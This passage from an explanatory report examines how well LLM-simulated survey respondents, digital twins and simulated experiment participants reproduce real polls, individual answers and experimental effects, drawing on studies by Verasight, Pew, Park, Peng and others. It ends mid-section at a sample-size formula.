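Root mean square error is the square root of the average squared miss, so it penalises large misses heavily. The margin is the gap between the two parties' shares, and an 8.3-point error on it means an error of about 4 points on each party's share. The third row of the table follows from the first two, because the squared error is the square of the average lean plus the variance of the misses around it:

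$$8.3^2=5.7^2+6.0^2$$

Much of the simulation's disadvantage therefore came from leaning further towards Republicans than real polls, which also leaned that way. Keeter (2026), in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, found that polls across the midterms got the direction right but generally understated the Democrats' advantage.

The result favours real polls only slightly. One extra correct winner out of 14 is weak evidence, and the races are not independent tests, because if a method misses a national swing, its forecast will be off in every state. Some of the simulated voters' accuracy also came from real data, since the frame already contained the last election's results. A forecast that repeated those results with a national adjustment might have come close too.

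Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits commercially if synthetic polls fail. The forecasts were fixed in advance and scored against public election returns, which limits how much that interest could have affected the outcome. But the test covers only one company's method, and a firm that sells simulated respondents might have built a better one. Verasight considers elections close to a best case for simulation, because people's parties and past votes predict so much of how they will vote.

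### Larger samples and newer models

Interviewing more people usually makes a survey more precise, but adding simulated respondents barely helped in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, another Verasight report, by Morris, Leff and Enns. Going from 500 to 5,000 simulated respondents reduced the average error from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

The statistics of sampling explain why. If half a population holds a view, the typical chance error in a random sample of $n$ people is

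$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{n}}$$

or 2.2 percentage points for 500 people and 0.7 for 5,000. A simulation has this chance error too, but it also has a systematic error, because the model misjudges what people think. Suppose the systematic error is 6.5 points. Squaring the two errors, adding them and taking the root gives a total of 6.9 points with 500 simulated respondents and 6.5 with 5,000. Even an infinite number would leave the 6.5.

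The usual margin of error is misleading for simulated respondents. A vendor who applied the standard formula to 5,000 of them would report a margin of plus or minus 1.4 points. This margin describes how much the answer would change if the vendor ran the same model again with new personas from the same population, not how far the answer is from the truth.

Changing the model can matter far more than adding respondents, but it is hard to know which model will do best. In its first test, in 2025, Verasight matched 1,500 simulated respondents to 1,500 real ones and tried five OpenAI models. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes the results for two standard questions, whether people approve of Donald Trump and which party they would support for Congress. The models missed the real shares by 4 to 23 points. The best was GPT-4o mini, a small and inexpensive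 model. When OpenAI released o3 and GPT-5 soon afterwards, Verasight found that both did worse. Larger models tend to score better on SimBench, but that trend is an average over many tasks and doesn't guarantee that an upgrade will improve a particular survey.

The researcher makes many other choices, such as which facts to include in each persona. Bisbee and colleagues found that leaving out party and ideology greatly increased the errors for politically charged groups, while leaving out demographics made almost no difference. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, maps these choices and shows that a few of them can dramatically change how well a silicon sample matches human data, even when each choice is defensible. Trying many versions will eventually produce a good match to human answers by luck, and a researcher who has no human answers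 to compare against can't tell which version is good.

### Rankings of consumer products

Some of the most favourable results come from market research. A company with twenty ideas for a new toothpaste mainly wants to find the most promising ones, and may not need to know exactly how many people would buy each. A simulation with large systematic errors can still identify the most promising ones.

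In a study with Colgate-Palmolive, the model played a consumer and wrote a sentence or two about whether it would buy a product, instead of giving a numerical rating. A program then compared the text with a reference statement for each point on the rating scale and used the similarities to divide the response's weight among the ratings. For example, "I might try it if it were cheaper" is close in meaning to "I'm not sure whether I would buy this", so most of its weight would go to the middle of the scale. The neighbouring ratings could also get a little weight, which isn't possible when the model gives a single number.

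According to *Synthetic respondents*, an online summary of research in this area, simulated consumers reached 90% of human test-retest reliability in ranking personal care products. Test-retest reliability here is how well human ratings of a set of products agree with a second round of human ratings. If the two rounds had a correlation of 0.80, simulated ratings with a correlation of 0.72 with the human ones would score 90%. The score is therefore not the percentage of answers that were correct. Each product's rating is also an average over many consumers, so errors about individuals can cancel out.

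Simulated ratings can correlate highly with people's ratings and still be wrong. If people give three products average ratings of 3.2, 3.5 and 3.8, and simulated consumers give them 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2, the correlation is perfect, but every simulated rating is too high and the differences between products are a third of their real size. The summary describes the study's response distributions as too narrow for absolute measurement. It also reports that the models tested by Kaiser and colleagues (2025) roughly matched consumers' overall rankings, but gave answers that were too positive and varied too little.

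For the toothpaste company, simulation is a promising way to cut twenty ideas to five, but the company shouldn't use the ratings to decide how many tubes to make. A company would also want to check the method on its own past products first, because the result for personal care may not carry over to other categories, such as insurance.

### Demographic groups

An overall estimate can be accurate even when the estimates for subgroups are not. In Verasight's first test, the best model was within about 4 points on Trump's approval rating, but the average error for core demographic groups was about 8 points. The error reached 15 points for Black respondents' disapproval of Trump and 30 points for some of the smallest groups.

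Part of the error for small groups comes from chance in the human survey, which makes simulation look somewhat worse than it is. A group that makes up 3% of 1,500 respondents has only 45 people, so chance alone would typically move the percentage who give a particular answer by about 7 points. Chance matters less for larger groups, and it can't easily account for an error of 30 points.

The Pew Research Center, which runs its own panel of real respondents, reached a similar conclusion with digital twins in September 2026. *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026) found that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of the same study, *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion* (2026), adds that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between groups and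 made some answers look nearly universal.

For the SimBench benchmark, Hu and colleagues asked models first about a whole population and then about one group within it. Scores fell by an average of 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they were and 5.0 for political groups, but only 1.5 for age and 1.2 for gender. The researchers had picked questions on which groups differed widely, so the losses would probably be smaller on an ordinary questionnaire. They also varied only one characteristic at a time, so the benchmark doesn't measure the harder task of simulating a group defined by several, such as young, rural, churchgoing women.

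Simulations can also understate group differences. In the Senate test, Verasight compared subgroup figures for its simulated voters with those from the CNN Voter Poll. The two sets of figures had a correlation of 0.79, and the simulation got the direction of most divides right but made them too small. Its errors were largest for young voters, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. These groups have weaker party ties, which makes their votes harder to predict.

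The way a study records answers can make it exaggerate or understate the differences between groups. Suppose a model gives young women a 60% chance of supporting a policy and young men a 45% chance. If the program records each persona's most likely answer, every young woman supports the policy and every young man opposes it, so the 15-point gap becomes 100 points. If the program keeps the probabilities, as Verasight's did, the gap stays at 15 points. If the true gap is 25 points, the first method exaggerates it and the second understates it, even though both use the same model and prompt.

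Political errors don't always go in the same direction either. Simulated respondents overstated disapproval of Trump in Verasight's 2025 test and overstated Republican votes in its 2026 test. The second test used a different model and a frame matched to an election that Trump won, which may account for the change. A pollster who had corrected for the first error by shifting every later estimate towards the Republicans would have made the Senate forecasts worse.

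There are also good results at this level of detail. *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (Porter, 2026), an article for political campaigners that is sceptical about simulation, cites a 2025 study of Chilean public opinion. The simulated answers were excellent on certain questions about trust, but accuracy varied a great deal between questions and between demographic groups. The researchers recommended careful calibration and more testing. Their result shows that simulation can succeed outside the United States, but it gives no rule for predicting which questions will work.

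### Familiar, new and factual questions

The kind of question is the best available guide to how closely simulated answers will match a population's. Simulations do best on questions that pollsters ask constantly and that divide people by party. THESEUS, the digital-twin system that Morris and colleagues tested, came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval rating and within 1.8 points on the vote for Congress. Polls of real people often differ from one another by that much.

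Such questions suit a language model because party alone is a strong predictor of the answer, and the persona usually includes the party. The model's training data also probably includes many published polls on the same subject. For the same reasons, the simulation adds little. Anyone who wants to know Trump's approval rating can look up this week's polling average for free. A simulated answer might still help with a breakdown that no poll has published, but the errors are larger for breakdowns.

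THESEUS's error rose to as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Morris and colleagues tried newer models, combinations of models and live news, but none of these helped, and some made the answers worse. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* covered a wider range of topics, using questions that pollsters and market researchers had submitted in December 2025. The company put them to 2,000 American adults and to a simulated copy of the same people. The simulation did not reproduce the human pattern of answers on either political or non-political questions.

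The main difficulty in replacing a survey with simulated respondents is that people commission surveys to learn something not yet known, such as the reaction to last night's debate or to a product that doesn't exist. The model has no earlier polls on these subjects to draw on, and the researcher has no human answers to check it against. A good record on familiar questions is poor evidence of accuracy on new ones, because familiar questions take the least skill to answer.

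Factual questions pose a different problem, because a model may answer them more accurately than people do. A simulated survey of public knowledge has to reproduce people's mistakes. If 60% of adults can name their country's finance minister, a simulation in which 98% can do so has failed. *Synthetic respondents* notes that Aher and colleagues (2022) found such a "hyper-accuracy distortion" when they simulated classic experiments with language models. Their models otherwise reproduced several well-known results.

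SimBench's results on factual questions are more encouraging. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 56.8 on one set and 53.0 on another, well above its overall score. The task may explain the difference. In SimBench, the model estimates the percentage of people who would choose each answer, and a model that has learned the right answer can still estimate how many people get it wrong. In a silicon sample, the model answers as one person at a time and must give wrong answers as often as real people do. Asking for percentages may well be the better method for surveys of knowledge, but Hu and colleagues did not compare the two methods on the same questions.

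Simulated respondents also rarely say they have no opinion. In Verasight's first test, about 3% of people answered "don't know" and the best model almost never did. Leaving out that 3% makes little difference to Trump's approval rating, because nearly everyone has a view of him, but on an obscure subject the missing "don't knows" can change the result. Suppose 35% of people support a bill on water rights, 25% oppose it and 40% have never heard of it. A simulation that kept the ratio of supporters to opponents but gave everyone an opinion would report a clear majority of 58% in favour, when only 35% of the public support the bill.

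## Can a simulation stand in for a particular person?

A simulated poll can be accurate even if none of its respondents matches a real person, because errors about individuals can cancel out. Other uses require accuracy about each person. For example, a researcher might want to fill in answers to questions that a respondent skipped, or a bank might want to know which customers would open a new kind of account. Two large studies have compared digital twins with the people they represent. One reported encouraging results and the other discouraging ones, mostly because the twins had to predict different things.

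### Two-hour interviews

In the summer of 2024, Park and colleagues recruited 1,052 American adults, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. Each participant first spoke for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which read questions from a script by the American Voices Project, a separate research programme. The script starts with the person's life story and moves on to family, work, health, money and politics. A language model also wrote about 82 follow-up questions per interview. The average participant spoke about 6,500 words.

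Participants then answered the General Social Survey and a 44-question personality test, played five games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

The team built five simulations of each participant, each from a prompt containing different information: demographics, a short self-description, survey answers, the interview transcript, or the transcript and survey answers together. In the November 2026 version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 answered the questions. The prompt never included the participant's answer to any question the model had to answer. The team also dropped 27 survey questions, leaving 150, because they nearly repeated an interview question, such as whether the participant's mother had worked for pay.

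| Method | Answers matched | Divided by retest | Progress from commonest answer to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Self-description | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Survey | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned model, interview and survey | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
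| Participants' own retest | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The third column uses the same scale as the widely quoted 85% figure from the 2024 version of the study, which used the older model GPT-4o. Park and colleagues divided each agent's accuracy by its participant's retest consistency, averaged the results, and reported that interview-based agents were 85% as accurate as the participants themselves. On the 150 remaining questions, the GPT-4o interview agents matched 65.6% of answers and scored 83% on this scale, only 8 points higher than the score from giving everyone the most common answer.

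Even so, the interviews clearly helped. To find out why, the team had a language model search the transcripts of 200 participants for answers to the survey questions. The typical transcript contained explicit answers to about 10% of the questions, and explicit or implied answers to 41%. For example, one participant mentioned having been on disability benefits for about 17 years, which implies having no supervisor at work. The transcripts covered about 70% of the questions on facts and behaviour but only about 25% of those on political and moral attitudes. The participants' manner of speaking added little, since bullet-point summaries of the interviews scored 68.7%, almost as much as the full transcripts.

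The fine-tuned model was Qwen3.5-27B, which anyone can download. The team trained it on other participants' interviews and survey answers, including their answers to the questions it would have to predict. When they trained it with demographics instead, it scored only 62.2%, so the training alone does not explain its success.

A conventional statistical model scored 72.6% after learning from other participants' answers to each question. With 200 answers per question, it scored 69.8%, about the same as the interview simulation. A researcher who can put a new question to 200 people in the panel may therefore not need a language model to predict how the others would answer. The language model's advantage is that it needs no answers to the new question.

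### Distortions across the sample

Better individual predictions don't guarantee a realistic sample. Park and colleagues measured eight distortions that earlier studies had found in simulated data. They prompted the model first with demographics, then with the interview and survey combined.

| Distortion | Measure | Demographics | Interview and survey | People | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
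| Biased averages | Distance from the human average, in human standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Variance compression | Standard deviation relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Distorted distributions | Earth mover's distance, in answer steps | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Over-correlated answers | Average strength of correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
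| Collapse onto one dimension | Share of variance on the first principal component | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
| Ideological sorting | Average strength of correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Inflated experimental effects | Median ratio of simulated to human effect size | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Hyper-rationality | Index of leaning towards the choice that earns the most | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

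The first principal component is the combination of answers that accounts for the most variation between people. When its share is high, one number, such as a position on the left-right political scale, predicts much of what a person will say. This component accounted for 14% of the variance among the real participants but 43% among their demographic simulations. The simulations were far too consistent, so one that opposed gun control, for instance, would too reliably hold every other conservative view.

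The last column shows how far the richer prompts moved each measure from its demographic value towards the human one. For variance compression, this is

$$\frac{0.87-0.70}{1-0.70}=57\%$$

Across all eight distortions, the median share of the gap closed was 53.5%. Reporting results this way makes the remaining errors look small because the initial errors were so large. Closing 60% of the gap in the correlations between questions still left them 75% stronger than in the human data, and experimental effects were still nearly five times too large. The fine-tuned model closed a median of 69% of the gaps.

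A simulation can also score well on some of these measures by being inaccurate. Simulations built from participants' short self-descriptions had the weakest correlations between questions and collapsed least onto one dimension, which put them closer to the human values than simulations built from interviews. But they were also the least accurate about individuals. Park and colleagues attribute the good scores to noise, because random errors weaken every correlation.

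The richer prompts did make the simulations more specific to each person. For 200 participants, the team also had the model answer with no information about the person. Simulations based on demographics matched these generic answers 75% of the time and the person's own answers 61% of the time. Those based on the interview and survey matched the generic answers 64% of the time and the person's own 73% of the time.

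### Economic games

Knowing more about a person improved accuracy in every part of the study except the games. In one of these, the dictator game, a participant receives \$5 and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. The other games test trust, cooperation and willingness to contribute to a shared fund.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the choices simulated from demographics were off by an average of 0.27, and those simulated from the interview and survey by 0.29. Predicting the average choice in each game for everyone gave an error of 0.28, so none of the prompted simulations was meaningfully better than ignoring the individual. The participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21.

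One likely reason is that the prompts contained almost no relevant information. None of the transcripts gave the person's choice in a game, and the model found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

The model also tended to make the choices that earn the most, and the richer prompts did not correct this. Fine-tuning reduced the average error to 0.24, but the fine-tuned model gave nearly everyone the same answer and made them contribute too much instead of too little.

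People are also hard to predict in these games. In a subset of 200 participants, only 53% of choices were the same two weeks later, compared with 80% of survey answers. Even a perfect account of someone's character would therefore leave a large error in predicting their choices. Park and colleagues propose that prompts also include records of actual behaviour, such as everyday computer use, collected with the person's consent.

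### Digital twins in 19 new studies

The second large study used Twin-2K-500, the public data set that Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) describe in *Database Report*. Its 2,058 participants spent about two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions over four waves. More than half were personality questions, and the rest covered demographics, cognitive ability, economic preferences, pricing and well-known experiments on bias. Peng and colleagues invited these people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, including trust in hiring algorithms, willingness to share a news article and interest in luxury goods.

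Each participant's twin was GPT-4.1 prompted with all of that person's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters of text. The twin then completed the same new studies as the person. The researchers compared the twins with demographic personas, an "empty" persona that contained no information, and random answers.

| | Individual accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
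| Empty persona | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The hundreds of extra answers raised the correlation by about a third compared with using demographics alone, but the gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

Both results are what a weak correlation should produce. Suppose a set of predictions has the right average and the best possible spread, and a correlation of $r$ with people's answers. Compared with predicting the average answer for everyone, these predictions multiply the typical error by

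$$\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

At a correlation of 0.197, the error falls by only 2%. The twins' answers were off by about 25% of the scale, so a 2% reduction is half a percentage point. Demographic personas, with a correlation of 0.145, could cut the error by 1%. The extra answers could therefore add only about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, which is also the difference in the table. Cutting the error by a fifth would require a correlation of 0.6.

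Full twins came close to standing in for particular people on one outcome, participants' ratings of how little control they felt they had. The twins' ratings had a correlation of 0.555 with the participants' own, compared with 0.105 for demographic personas. The average error was 9.3% of the scale for the twins and 10.8% for the personas.

A researcher who only wants to rank people may care more about correlation than accuracy, but an average correlation of 0.2 is weak for that purpose too. If the answers follow a bell curve, the twins would put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with about 55% for demographic personas and 50% for a coin toss.

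The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their average answer was typically 0.35 human standard deviations from the human average, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying about ten people. Individual twins' answers were also closer to those of the demographic personas and the empty persona than to those of their own human counterparts.

The twins tended to be more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. The twins' answers showed more acceptance of hiring algorithms and targeted advertising than their human counterparts' answers did, and a stronger belief that people are fair. The twins also tended to answer factual questions perfectly, unlike their counterparts.

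Peng and colleagues tried other models, including GPT-5 and versions of Gemini and DeepSeek, but GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 0 did best, with a correlation of 0.232. Replacing the full record with a summary a tenth as long made little difference. They also trained a conventional statistical model on real answers to each new question. It needed about 180 participants to match the twins' correlation, but only about 75 to match their accuracy. Even with 650 participants, its correlation stayed below 0.29, so the earlier answers may contain limited information about these outcomes.

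### Question averages and individual differences

A model can score well on individual accuracy by predicting how people in general answer each question. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) separates this from predicting how a particular person differs. It splits each answer into the average for that question and the person's deviation from it, then uses repeated answers to split the deviation further.

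Suppose the average support for a congestion charge is 40 out of 100, and Ruth answers 70 in March and 66 in April. She is 30 points above average the first time and 26 the second, so roughly 28 points of the difference are stable, and the rest is noise that no one could predict. If Ruth's answers are 5 points above average across all questions, perhaps because she tends to agree with things, then 5 of the 28 points come from that general habit and the other 23 reflect her view of this charge.

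In Twin-2K-500, participants answered some questions twice, and 61% of the variance in the deviations was stable. Almost all of the stable variance (55 of the 61 percentage points) was specific to particular questions, like Ruth's 23 points. The language model recovered about a tenth of that question-specific part, whereas people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%. Human inconsistency therefore explains only part of the twins' failure, because most of what they missed was stable.

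Ahn and colleagues also compared language models with a rule that predicts the average answer to each question for every person. The rule was more accurate in all four data sets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The data sets included the 19 twin studies and the simulated voters from Argyle and colleagues' 2023 work. Like Chen and colleagues' lookup table, the rule needs real answers to the question being tested, but its success still means that high accuracy in these data sets was not evidence that the models captured anything specific to the individuals.

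In the 19 twin studies, the squared correlation between predicted and real deviations was 0.1% for empty personas, 2.2% for personas with only demographics and 4.4% for full twins. When Ahn and colleagues matched each participant with another participant's predictions, the squared correlation fell to almost zero. Richer personas therefore added information about individuals, although demographics alone provided half of it.

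The records in the prompts contained more information about each person than the language model extracted. Ahn and colleagues applied ridge regression, a standard statistical method, to the same records and trained it on other participants' answers to each question. It reached 9.0% in the twin studies, twice the language model's figure, and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, where the language model reached 5.3%. The language model had no such answers to learn from.

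Fine-tuning made the twins look more realistic without making them more individual. In the 19 studies, a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on participants' earlier answers had 93% of the human spread on a typical question, compared with 63% for the original model. But it recovered less than half as much of the question-specific signal as the original, a loss that measuring only the spread would have missed.

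Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model improved on both counts, probably because they trained it on other participants' answers to the same questions it was later tested on. The twins' model had to predict answers to new questions.

### Why the two studies disagree

The correlations in the two studies are not directly comparable. Park and colleagues' interview simulations had a correlation of 0.83 with participants' personality scores, while Peng and colleagues' twins averaged about 0.2. Park and colleagues computed their figure within each person, across five traits, which usually gives a higher result. Even demographic personas scored 0.73 on this measure, although their predictions were no closer to participants' scores than the sample average was.

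The correlation for the interview simulations falls from 0.83 to 0.56 when it is computed across people, as Peng and colleagues do. In the economic games it falls from 0.48 to 0.11. The across-people correlation is the relevant one for most researchers, who want to know things like which participants are more outgoing or generous than others.

The calculation method therefore explains part of the disagreement, but 0.56 is still much higher than 0.2. Some of the remaining difference is because a personality score averages several answers, which reduces noise, whereas many of Peng and colleagues' outcomes were measured with single questions.

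The choice of model seems to matter less. When Park and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5, accuracy on the General Social Survey rose by about 4 points for both demographic and interview simulations, so the interviews' advantage stayed at about 9 points. Peng and colleagues also tested other models and found no large gain.

The most convincing explanation is how closely the prompt relates to the question. The General Social Survey asks several questions on many of its subjects, so Park and colleagues' survey prompts usually included answers to related questions. When they ran the same check on the surveys as on the interviews, a participant's other answers gave or implied the missing one 55% of the time. Peng and colleagues tested twins on subjects that the earlier questionnaires often barely covered. Someone's personality scores and performance on logic puzzles are little help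 in predicting whether they would share a particular news story.

Results within each data set support this explanation. Park and colleagues' simulations did well on survey questions but poorly on the economic games, although the people, prompts and model were the same. In Twin-2K-500, Ahn and colleagues found that the language model recovered about a quarter of the question-specific signal on ten questions about support for policies, but less than 1% on 29 other questions. The prompts included party and ideology, which help predict views on policy. Ahn and colleagues caution that they can't tell from this comparison whether the prompts lacked information about the other questions or the model failed to use it.

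The two studies also differ in how far outsiders can check them. Peng and colleagues published their data and code. Park and colleagues published their code and share the survey responses with researchers, but not the interviews, which would be hard to anonymise. Three of them co-founded Simile, the firm that builds agents for Gallup, but only after collecting the data. The latest version of their paper includes much of what critics need, including the score for the most common answer and the correlations across people.

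### Related answers and the cost of collecting them

*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) studied retirement attitudes using prompts closely related to the questions. It simulated people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain who had taken part in a European survey of health, ageing and retirement. One set of agents received seven demographic facts about each person, and the other received those facts plus about 175 survey answers. Both sets then answered questions about planning ahead, financial risk and financial knowledge.

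The demographic agents' opinions clustered around the average. They also answered too many financial questions correctly and said "don't know" too rarely. The agents with survey answers made the same errors to a lesser degree.

Garzón and colleagues then tried to reproduce an American study of retirement saving, using agents built from the General Social Survey. The original study found that people save more if they think further ahead, tolerate more financial risk and know more about retirement planning. It also found that these traits interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the others. For example, financial knowledge might make a large difference to the savings of people who plan ahead and almost none to those who don't.

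Both kinds of agent reproduced the separate effects, but only those with survey answers produced significant interactions. Even then, some effects had the wrong size or direction. The study covers a narrow subject and is not fully independent of Park and colleagues' work, with which it shares two authors. Still, it suggests that richer personas have a benefit that may not show up in average accuracy, because a demographic agent can reproduce the obvious relations without the subtler ones.

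Rich personas are expensive. Park and colleagues paid each participant \$60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. They argue that the expense makes sense when researchers will reuse the simulations many times on related subjects, but not when, for example, the interview is about fashion and the later questions are about exercise.

A shorter interview might be enough. When the team deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy on the General Social Survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A 24-minute interview might not do as well, though, because the remaining fragments came from a two-hour conversation and could still cover many parts of the person's life.

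## Do simulated participants reproduce experimental results?

An experiment compares people who received a treatment with people who didn't, so a simulation can reproduce the result even if some answers are wrong. If all the simulated participants are one point too trusting, the error appears in both groups and cancels when the researcher subtracts one average from the other. Simulations usually get the direction of an effect right and often rank effects well, but they tend to make effects too large, and they find effects where human studies found none.

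### Running a simulated experiment

To simulate an experiment, a researcher starts with the text that human participants read. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds published privacy experiments this way. In one of them, some simulated participants receive a plain invitation to a survey, and others receive the same invitation with a detailed promise of confidentiality. Their personas match the original sample in age, sex, education and income. For each persona, the model outputs whether the person would attend or decline. The researcher then calculates the difference in attendance rates between the two groups and compares it with the difference in the human study.

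Researchers can compare simulated and human results on the direction of an effect, its rank among other effects, its size or its statistical significance. Suppose a human experiment and a simulation both test three leaflets about recycling, with 500 participants per group.

| | Human effect (Cohen's $d$) | Significant? | Simulated effect | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet A | 0.05 | No | 0.15 | Yes |
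| Leaflet B | 0.15 | Yes | 0.45 | Yes |
| Leaflet C | 0.20 | Yes | 0.60 | Yes |

The simulated effects all have the right direction and correlate perfectly with the human ones, so someone using the simulation would correctly pick leaflet C. But each simulated effect is three times as large as the human one, and leaflet A appears to work even though the human experiment found no clear evidence that it does.

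A single score can hide these differences. For experiments on behaviour, Li and colleagues divide the rate of a behaviour in one condition by its rate in the other. When this ratio $r$ is between 1 and 100, the score is

$$50+50\,\frac{\ln r}{\ln 100}$$

The scoring formula rewards exaggerated effects. If 70% of people reveal a secret on a casual website and 50% do so on a formal one, a simulation that matched those figures exactly would score only 54. Some set-ups scored above 95, which requires the behaviour to be more than 60 times as common in one condition as in the other. Across all 30 tests, which also cover attitudes and correlations, 12 models averaged between 50 and 64, and newer and larger models did not reliably do better.

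### Ranking effects

In the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. The original researchers had preregistered the experiments, meaning they recorded their plans in advance. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the human ones.

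*Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), in the version published in *Nature*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 predicted the results about as accurately as pooled human forecasts did. Combining the two was more accurate than using either alone, according to a commentary on the study by the economist Bickley (2026). The simulated effects were about twice as large as the real ones.

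A high correlation across many experiments may not help with choosing between similar treatments. Some of the correlation can come from easy contrasts, such as predicting that a vivid news story will shift opinions about that story more than a one-line reminder will shift party loyalty. Megastudies are closer to the problem of choosing a treatment, because they test many treatments against the same outcome. Ashokkumar and colleagues found lower correlations in 15 megastudies with 606 effects, although pooled expert forecasts did no better.

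Researchers can also ask a model to forecast an experiment's results directly instead of simulating the participants. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, did this for one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. The effects all came from a single study, so GPT-4 may not match experts on other studies.

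Realistic simulated answers are weak evidence that a simulation estimates treatment effects accurately. Li (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, measured the realism of simulated responses and the accuracy of the effects estimated from them, using an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. The two were only weakly correlated, and choosing the model or prompt with the most realistic answers sometimes made the estimated effects less accurate. The pattern was the same in two more cross-national experiments. This makes sense because a simulation could reproduce the control group's answers perfectly and still misjudge how much the treatment changes people's responses.

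### Published experiments and null results

In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024), Cui, Li and Zhou used GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 to simulate 156 experiments from leading psychology and management journals. Participants in these experiments read an invented scenario, such as a dispute with a manager, and said how they would react. *Nature Computational Science* published the study in 2025.

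Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects (the effects of one treatment alone), but the effects were two to three times as large as in people. When the original study found no significant effect, the models produced one 68% to 83% of the time.

These rates mean that a significant simulated result is poor evidence that an effect exists. Suppose a researcher simulates tests of 100 hypotheses, 50 of them true. At rates near the middle of those ranges, about 38 of the true hypotheses and 38 of the false ones would come out significant, so the results wouldn't help the researcher tell them apart. This calculation is rough, because it assumes that the false positives are in the predicted direction and that a null result in people means there was no effect, when the human study may have been too small to detect one.

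Li Ning, who led the research, suggests an explanation in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*. People are distracted and differ from one another, while hundreds of simulated participants are the same model answering repeatedly. Answers within each simulated group therefore vary little, which makes a trivial difference between groups look reliable. For example, a change of wording might move the average answer by 0.1 points with 200 participants per group. With a standard deviation of 1.5, as there might be in people, the difference is 0.7 standard errors and could easily be chance. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the same difference is 3.3 standard errors and highly significant, but this shows only that the model responds to the wording.

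The published results are an imperfect benchmark. Aarhus University's *Replicability under the microscope* describes a large project that retested findings from 164 social science papers using new or independent data. Only about half held up, and the effects were often weaker than first reported. Cui and colleagues simulated different papers, but a simulation that reproduces four-fifths of published effects may well be reproducing some that aren't real. If the published effects are also too large, the simulated ones exaggerate the true effects by more than two to three times.

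The problem persists in newer models. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) repeated 15 of the experiments with GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They also tested Chiron, a version of the Qwen model they had fine-tuned on data that included 63 of the other experiments.

| | Four general models | Chiron |
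|---|---|---|
| Effects in the right direction (of 42) | 79–83% | 90% |
| Correlation with human effect sizes (25 effects) | 0.54–0.70 | 0.87 |
| Average error in Cohen's $d$ (25 effects) | 0.80–3.90 | 0.22 |
| Significant human effects found (53 tests) | 29–31 | 20 |
| Human null results recognised (same 53 tests) | 2–5 | 14 |

The three leading models had average errors of at least 1.25, more than six times a typical small effect of 0.2. The smaller Qwen model had the lowest error of the four. In one experiment, the participants simulated by a leading model all gave the same answer within each group, so the standard deviation was zero and $d$ was undefined.

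At least 14 of the 53 comparisons were null in people, since Chiron correctly identified that many. Even on the count most favourable to them, the general models therefore found effects in nearly two-thirds of the null comparisons. Yet they beat Chiron on the paper's overall significance score, because correctly identifying a null result does not raise that score. A model that labels almost everything significant will do well on any test made up mainly of experiments that found effects.

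### Planning a sample size

Before running an experiment, researchers use a power calculation to decide how many people they need. Power is the chance of detecting an effect that exists, and the usual target is 80%. For two groups and the standard 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is about

$$n=\frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

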